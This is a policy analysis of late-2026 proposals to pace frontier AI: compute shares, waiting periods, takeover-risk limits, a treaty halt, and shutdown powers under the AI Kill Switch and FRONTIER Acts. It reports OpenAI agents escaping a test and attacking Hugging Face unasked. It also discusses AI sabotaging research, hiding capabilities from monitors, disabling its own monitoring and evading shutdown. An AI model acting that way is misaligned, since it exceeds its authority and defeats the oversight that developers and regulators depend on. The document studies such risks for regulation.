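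In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on AI laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They want the laboratories to negotiate it jointly and outsiders to verify it. They address the laboratories because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they say the framework would not replace legislation. The statement leaves the terms to the laboratories and does not mention the antitrust problem.

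In an essay later that month, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

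He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

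Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend that time on alignment (making a system's behaviour match what its developers intend), more testing, more careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

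Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from misuse but does not address Amodei's main worry, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

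### A pause and minimum compute shares

The July statement did not specify how a government would slow the industry. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four mechanisms for U.S. law. The group had spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as the government became able to run them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. Companies could keep selling access to existing models but would have no chips free to train new ones. Some progress would continue, because staff could still find ways to make inference more efficient, and companies might generate training data early and save it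 until the pause ended. The group sees the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off.

The next mechanism would allow some research to resume. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes or for donations to safety nonprofits. If the developer of Alder, the imaginary model described earlier, had 100,000 chips, it could use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable.

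The large customer share lets companies keep earning money but creates a loophole. A developer could have an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data, or train on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and have auditors inside the companies check the allocations.

Requiring publication would spare regulators from having to separate safety research from capability research. That is hard to do because most AI research improves both, and a company knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does. Auditors would mainly check whether the company had published the work it did on the chips reserved for safety research. A company that used those chips to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor.

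But a company that has to publish its code may keep its newest methods out of safety experiments, so the results may reveal little about its newest models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, allow some exceptions for code that reveals trade secrets, and raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement produced useful work.

The group estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the rule began once AI systems had fully automated software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder, and that ideas from the published safety research would be worth another 5 percent of compute to developers. In effect, about 10 percent of computing power would still go into more capable models. The group concludes that the shares would provide much more time, but that most of it would come while AI systems were still relatively weak. It would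 prefer the time to come later, when the danger is greater and more capable systems could help with safety research.

A fixed share also allows a company more chips as it grows. If Alder's developer expanded to a million chips, its 5 percent would be 50,000 chips, ten times as many as before. The group wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, so the regulator would have to keep tightening them as companies built more data centres.

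### Older models for AI research

Instead of limiting compute shares, the government could restrict which models may help with research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI R&D. Alder finished training in January, so under this rule it could not work on Alder 2 until October.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter, though a government agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait that could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company may still use a new model for security and safety research during those two weeks once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

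The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how much of the newest model's research ability a company could use under each rule, at two invented rates of progress. The figures are for a company that trains new models continuously, so it always has one just old enough to use.

| Wait before a model may assist research | If research ability doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
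|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 97% | 85% |
| 90 days (upper end of Amodei's proposal) | 84% | 36% |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 59% | 4% |

When progress is slow, even the nine-month rule leaves researchers with more than half of the newest model's ability, but when progress is very fast it removes nearly all of that ability, which would slow progress down. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. In the group's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute shares while systems are weak and slower progress once they are strong.

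The wait would also prevent a model that secretly worked against its developers from immediately sabotaging their research or training its successor to share its goals. The public would get access to a new model before the company used it for research, which reverses the usual order and gives outsiders time to find its faults. But auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI R&D, and companies could exploit any exception for testing or safety work.

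Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods in Amodei's plan are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The table supports part of Yoon's criticism. If research ability doubled every two months, Anthropic's staff would still have access to a model with 85 percent of the newest model's ability during the 14-day wait.

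### A monthly limit on risk

Compute shares and waiting periods slow progress whether or not it is dangerous at the time. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the danger directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a maximum.

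The group illustrates the idea with numbers, which it stresses are very uncertain. It assumes that at full speed the industry would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75 percent chance of a takeover. It also assumes that a risk limit could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it says, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

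If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of a takeover every month for 18 months, the total is 54 company-months, and the probability of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. At full speed, a 75 percent total would correspond to a risk of about 2.5 percent per company per month. The calculation assumes that each company's failures are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed safety method, their failures would tend to coincide, and the total would be somewhat lower.

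It also assumes that the dangerous period still lasts 18 months, although a limit is meant to lengthen it. If the period grew to 30 months, a risk of 1 percent a month would add up to about 60 percent. To hold the total at 40 percent, the monthly maximum would have to be just under 0.6 percent. A monthly maximum therefore doesn't cap the overall risk, and a regulator would also need to set a maximum for the whole transition.

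Even the 1 percent limit is far looser than the standards of other industries. The group notes that U.S. aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent chance per month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly rate. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to meet the 1 percent limit, because each training run could produce a system more capable than anyone had planned for.

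The advantage of a risk limit over a fixed compute share is that a company can meet the limit by working more safely instead of more slowly. For example, it could choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model that it catches trying to influence the training of its successor.

The scheme's weakness is that it depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse, because they apply to every company equally and an auditor can count chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already assesses risks at several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR's report gives no numerical probabilities. A government that adopted the limit now would have no established way to calculate whether a company exceeded it.

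### Caps that lift when a safety standard is met

A fixed cap, such as the yearly doubling of compute that held back Alder 2 in the earlier example, applies no matter how well safety research is going. A cap can instead depend on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this approach to limits on computing power. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not specify what they should be.

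Suppose the agency sets a threshold at the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. A developer whose model crosses it must show that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by the model to leave its test environment, and that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the weights. Tests during training show that Alder 2 has crossed the threshold. The company stops the run, spends five months improving its monitoring and security, satisfies outside testers and resumes. A rival that had done this work in advance would not have to stop.

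Such a rule gives companies a reason to do safety research, because the first to meet the standard can move ahead first. The delay also ends when the company has done the work, so nobody has to guess beforehand whether six months or two years will be enough. The state legislators and the Institute for Progress want similar conditions. The legislators asked the companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race for capability, and the Institute would define thresholds in advance and shift companies' resources once a model crossed one.

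The rule's effect depends almost entirely on how demanding the standard is. A standard that companies can meet by filing a report would leave development unchanged, while one that nobody can meet would halt it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports Amodei's calls for risk assessments and outside tests but doubts that they would have enough force, because a determined company could satisfy a reporting rule without becoming safer. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case regulation could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

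Anthropic's lobbying is also a reason for caution about its chief executive's proposal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but points out that Anthropic had by then promoted only one federal bill, the October draft, which contains nothing like a cap tied to a safety standard. Bullock says he would change his opinion of Anthropic if it put significant resources behind a bill that did what the essay describes.

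### A halt instead of a slower pace

Others believe that a slower approach to superintelligence would still end in disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement to stop its development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented an early version with 16 articles and warned that the details might change.

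The draft would create an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and let the agency monitor medium-sized ones. They would move any group of AI chips more powerful than eight Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000, into facilities that the agency could inspect. The agency would also track new chips from the few factories that make them, and a country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could demand an inspection. The options against a government that broke the rules would range from sanctions to destroying the infrastructure.

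The draft also bans AI research. Scher admits this is one of the plan's weak points, because other countries would find it hard to verify compliance. He still thinks the ban is necessary, because a ban on large training runs alone would let researchers keep improving the algorithms.

One version of the rules would allow inference and small experiments to continue. Scher considered that safe in August 2025 because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If one already existed, the agreement would also have to restrict running it. After the Hugging Face breach, negotiators would find it harder to leave existing models out of the talks.

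Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would end once the government had written those rules, even if no one had shown that more powerful systems could be safe. An American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue, a gap that MIRI's agreement tries to close.

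Supporters of a halt give two main reasons for rejecting a slower pace. One is that nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes uncontrollable. Scher compares development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Driving more slowly delays the fall but prevents it only if the driver sees the edge in time to stop.

The other reason is that safety research may need far more time than a slowdown in one country can provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore provide about a year, while an international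 agreement might provide decades. In the group's own illustration, even the best-run domestic scheme leaves a 40 percent chance of takeover.

Amodei gives three replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology promises great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be built safely. He also thinks researchers still have a great deal to learn from current models. This supports slowing down at the present level of ability, but it doesn't clearly count against a halt, because researchers could keep studying existing models while nobody trained more powerful ones.

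Zvi notes that the objection about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that leaves China out. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If so, the dispute is mostly about whether countries can reach and enforce such an agreement. If not, Amodei's case depends on AI's benefits and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Zvi finds no explanation of that confidence in the essay.

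A halt might also be dangerous when it ended. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up under an international agreement that barred companies from using them to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all those chips at once and advance faster than before. The group's plan for 2040 therefore includes arrangements for countries to destroy one another's computing power. A slowdown of only a year would build up a smaller stockpile of chips.

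The AI Futures Project has moved closer to supporting a halt in AI development. In August its members disagreed about whether to start slowing development aggressively at once or wait until AI systems could automate software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. On 1 December Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

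## The case for free release backed by emergency shutdown powers

Approval rules and pace limits hold back every powerful AI model, including those that would never hurt anyone. Supporters of emergency shutdown powers would let developers release models without asking permission. Each developer would have to keep a working way to stop its models, and an official would have the authority to order a shutdown.

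The argument is based on how hard it is to predict what a model will do. For months, customers used the imaginary model Alder on tasks and with software that its evaluators had never seen. Officials who rely on forecasts will block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, but they can base a shutdown order on what a model has done.

A reliable shutdown also makes a check before release less valuable, because it reduces H, the harm that no later action could avert. If L is the total harm and a shutdown would avert a share s of it, then H = (1 − s) × L. In the earlier example, the expected damage was $10 billion per release and the check was worth up to $2 billion, assuming a shutdown would avert nothing. If a shutdown averted 90 percent of the harm, the check would be worth at most $200 million, while the shutdown power by itself would be worth $9 billion.

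The share s depends on the kind of danger. Agents that break into one network after another do more damage every hour, so stopping them early prevents most of it. If someone has already learned from a model how to make a dangerous virus, turning the model off achieves very little. The case for free release is therefore much stronger for misbehaving agents than for biological weapons.

Some prominent supporters of shutdown powers want other rules as well. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models and to require incident reports and set liability rules, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

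### California's "full shutdown" clause

S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained an early version of the idea. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version of it, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer that had published its weights would not have had to stop copies controlled by other people.

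The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have a way to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. These companies could then have stopped a system even if its developer refused to act or had lost control of it.

S.B. 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it did not let an official order a shutdown directly. The state's attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

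### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would run the scheme.

The bill has a cost test for the AI system and a revenue test for the company, which must have received $500 million in revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. To be covered, the company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism.

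That last phrase could be read in two ways. If it means all of a company's expensive AI systems together, every large developer qualifies. If it means one particular system, a model released in April would have earned nothing the year before, so the company would not have to be able to shut it down until the following year at the earliest. The bill may also miss a developer that only publishes weights for download, since a download is not obviously a hosted service. Homeland Security could correct such gaps when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

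A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring the milder steps described earlier, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability. A company would take these steps if there was evidence of a credible risk, and match them to how severe and immediate the risk was. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations may need a few hours to switch to a backup, and slowing the model rather than shutting it down could give the hospital that time.

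The rules for companies would be due within 90 days of enactment, but CISA would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies might therefore have to build a shutdown mechanism before they had official guidance on it.

The emergency power begins with a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
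- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Much of this list doesn't require harm, so an agent that quietly disabled its own monitoring would qualify before it had done any damage. That gives officials a chance to act early. But the loss-of-control definition is very broad. If an agent asked to book a flight also booked an unwanted hotel, it would, on a literal reading, have pursued an unintended goal. Homeland Security's action must be proportionate, so it could hardly justify shutting down a model over a hotel room, but companies would struggle to know which events to report. They would have 15 days to report each one,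 which is a long time if a system is spreading through other companies' networks.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, although a credible risk would be enough for the milder measures. If a model gave useful help to an amateur making a virus, the Secretary might have to wait until at least ten people had died, unless the model had also hidden something or escaped control.

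Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, tell users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check compliance through audits, remote data or inspections, and report to Congress.

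The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

Under this arrangement, a company cannot keep a dangerous model running by filing an appeal. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting it once the company has fixed the fault. If Alder's developer needed three months to repair the model, it would miss both deadlines and depend on the Secretary's goodwill to put Alder back into service.

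### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also lets developers release models without government approval. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. The largest developers must also hire government-licensed assessors to examine how well they manage catastrophic risks, but the assessors don't have to approve a model before its release.

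Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The table compares this power with the one in Lieu's bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
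| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Court review | Within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Must companies maintain a shutdown capability? | Yes | No |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

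The bill then defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under this wording, the disaster can be some way off as long as the risk is present. A model that could help someone make a virus presents a risk today, even if an attack might take a year to prepare. The Secretary could reasonably argue for acting before anyone died, which Lieu's bill might not allow. A company could reply that "imminent" must still mean soon, and the courts would have to decide.

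Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, so it covers a well-funded newcomer with no products on the market. The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary would have no emergency power over it until Congress changed the law.

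The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It could apply to only certain users or uses, or allow the model to keep running under specified safeguards.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder's developer on 10 September. The developer has until 20 September to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary must decide by 20 October, and the provisional order ends on 25 October at the latest. The Secretary then has five days to issue a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary misses that deadline, Alder can return to service, and another provisional order would require materially different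 facts.

A final order issued on 20 October would end on 18 January. To renew it for up to another 90 days, the Secretary would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could apply at any point to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met the order's conditions or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

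At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The bill doesn't define "adequate". At every renewal, the government must again justify keeping the model off the market, while the developer never has to prove that the model is safe. This protects companies against a suspension that drags on because nobody reviews it, but a model could also return to the market unrepaired if a new Secretary declined to renew the order.

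The FRONTIER Act gives companies less protection in the first weeks. An official at the Commerce Department can conduct the hearing, and the courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. A developer might therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge to approve any suspension, which guards better against a vindictive official but would take longer in an emergency.

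Other provisions make final and provisional orders harder to evade. An order binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and works with the developer to continue the suspended activity. It also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Alder's developer could not retrain the model slightly and relaunch it under another name. But someone with no connection to the developer who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model would probably not have to stop.

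Section 8 would also restrict the government, because it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of such a law can point to the improvised federal interventions of 2026. In a commentary on an earlier draft of the bill, LawAI called it a serious problem that officials relied on legally doubtful powers, designed for other purposes, without due process for the company. However, officials could still act under other laws if they gave a different reason, such as a smaller risk.

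The same provision could conflict with Lieu's bill. The FRONTIER Act rules out using any other law to restrict a model on these grounds unless that law expressly refers to Section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only the Commerce Secretary may respond to an imminent catastrophe. The bills would otherwise complement each other, since one requires companies to build a way to stop their models and the other has the more detailed procedure for ordering them to do so.

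### Testing and unreleased models

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the text is timestamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. This may be why the bill is so poorly suited to the breach.

The bill excludes structured testing, where the breach began, for a good reason. Testers deliberately provoke models into lying or attacking, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would have an incentive to test less. But a test can harm people outside the company, and the bill excludes even tests that do.

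Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and another company's servers are not one. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and a court could reasonably agree with either side.

The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as limited to systems offered to third parties, but the bill uses that condition to define covered companies, and defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing power used. A company that qualifies because of the models it already sells might therefore have to be able to shut down its expensive internal models too. Under either reading, a new company with no products would be exempt, however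 dangerous its first model was.

Congress could fix both problems with a few words. It could limit the testing exclusion to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment, and state that a covered company's duties extend to models it has not released.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the same case more directly, since its emergency power expressly includes development and internal use. Its only exemption for testing applies when a model deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach as a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and to state whether it involved internal use. On the day the bill was introduced, Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin cited the breach as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from the Office of Rep.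 Trahan.

An order would have been harder to justify than a report. The Commerce Secretary would have needed evidence that further use of the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The breach itself didn't have to cause that much harm, and the bill lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the dangers. But officials would still have had to explain how an intrusion at one technology company could lead to harm on that scale. Lieu's bill counts loss of control whatever the damage, so officials would not have needed that explanation under it if they could show that the testing exclusion didn't apply.

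The FRONTIER Act also gives officials ways to learn about dangerous internal models before an incident. Every three months, large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. An assessor would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's draft, the deadline is counted from the end of the assessment.

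Even so, an order can only follow an incident or a warning. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules could apply before a test begins and keep an agent away from outside systems. They would also move the bill away from free release and towards regulating how companies develop models.

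### Trahan's revision and the bills' prospects

Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It includes the power to order better safeguards and changes the bill's effect on state law. The original bill would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

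A state law requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, as S.B. 1047 would have done, appears to fall outside all three areas, so states might be able to pass one under either version. Whether states could pass stricter reporting laws would depend on who decides if a state law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast raises in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does, but from fewer companies.

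The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him. She had not released the full text by late November, so the wording of Section 8 could still change.

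Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Lieu's bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the House had referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then and told Bloomberg Government that the idea was "common sense". If he fails, he will be in a better position to try again in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

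## The case against mandatory approval and pace limits

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said that the administration might order a process to ensure that such models were released only after being "proven safe". Think tanks that favour light regulation objected, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June made government testing voluntary. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the administration credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

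Opponents often run several objections together, though each needs its own answer. Some count mainly against approval rules and others mainly against pace limits.

### The cost of delay

Developers release new models every few months. Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, doubts that federal reviewers could keep up. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion article (Washington Examiner, 2026), compares AI approval to drug approval, which it blames for holding back promising medicines. People who would have benefited from a delayed product seldom know what they missed, so they put little pressure on the regulator to hurry.

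These lost benefits are part of C, the cost, in the earlier formula for the value of a check. Suppose Alder would save its users $10 billion a year. A six-week review costs them about $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion the check was worth in the earlier example. A six-month review costs them $5 billion, so it is worth doing only if the extra time lets examiners catch more than half of the dangerous models instead of one in five.

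Estimates of what an approval rule would cost are scarce. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, expects the federal government to gain about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrides state AI laws, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an approval rule.

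An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, argues that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress today also slows progress tomorrow. This is a strong objection to a pace limit. If a company could quadruple its training compute every year but a cap allows only a doubling, then after three years it has 8 times its original compute instead of 64. Supporters of a cap want this slowdown because they think faster progress would outrun safety research. The delay from a review does not compound in this way. If each review takes six weeks and the developer keeps working during it, the tenth model is six weeks late, just as the first was.

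The length of a review is also negotiable. A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

Delay can also reduce safety. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in remarks that the advocacy group Encode reproduces, says barriers to release would lengthen the period when companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine. A rule giving outside evaluators access to models during internal use would address much of this criticism.

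A delay can also help defenders. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), oppose most restrictions on releases but accept that tests before deployment could give defenders time to prepare for what a new model can do.

### Incumbents and open-weight developers

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) accepts that Altman's safety concerns in 2023 were genuine but says economists were not surprised that a market leader asked for licensing. Lyons expects a licensing scheme to leave fewer companies in the market and make their products more alike, because all would have to meet the same requirements.

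Thresholds partly address this objection. A $5 million review, for example, would equal less than 2 percent of what Alder's developer spent on compute, but half the budget of a company training a $10 million model. Most proposals would exempt the smaller company. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building frontier systems at between five and ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Thresholds help less when a newcomer is about to cross one, and they don't address Lyons's worry that licensed products would become more alike.

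Open-weight developers have more reason to worry about mandatory approval. A regulator can withdraw its approval of a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights, so a cautious official would refuse open-weight models more often. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to spread. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to restrict open models too, and perhaps customers' access to hosted ones. The two ask supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

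Opponents cite encryption as a precedent. The U.S. government once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Supporters of approval can reply that encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws also helps attackers. But they would still have to accept that developers might never be allowed to publish some models' weights.

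### Regulating models or their uses

A model that can write attack code can also repair a hospital's software, and an approval requirement applies to the company that built the model rather than the person who misuses it. Castro would punish misuse after it happens, as the law does with fraud and defamation.

Lyons adds that the comparison with medicines fails because a drug's chemical properties are fixed and examiners can measure its risks. A language model responds to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and its developers can't predict all its failures, so a safety certificate might give people false confidence. Carpenter (2024) also finds that drug-style approval fits AI poorly, because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms.

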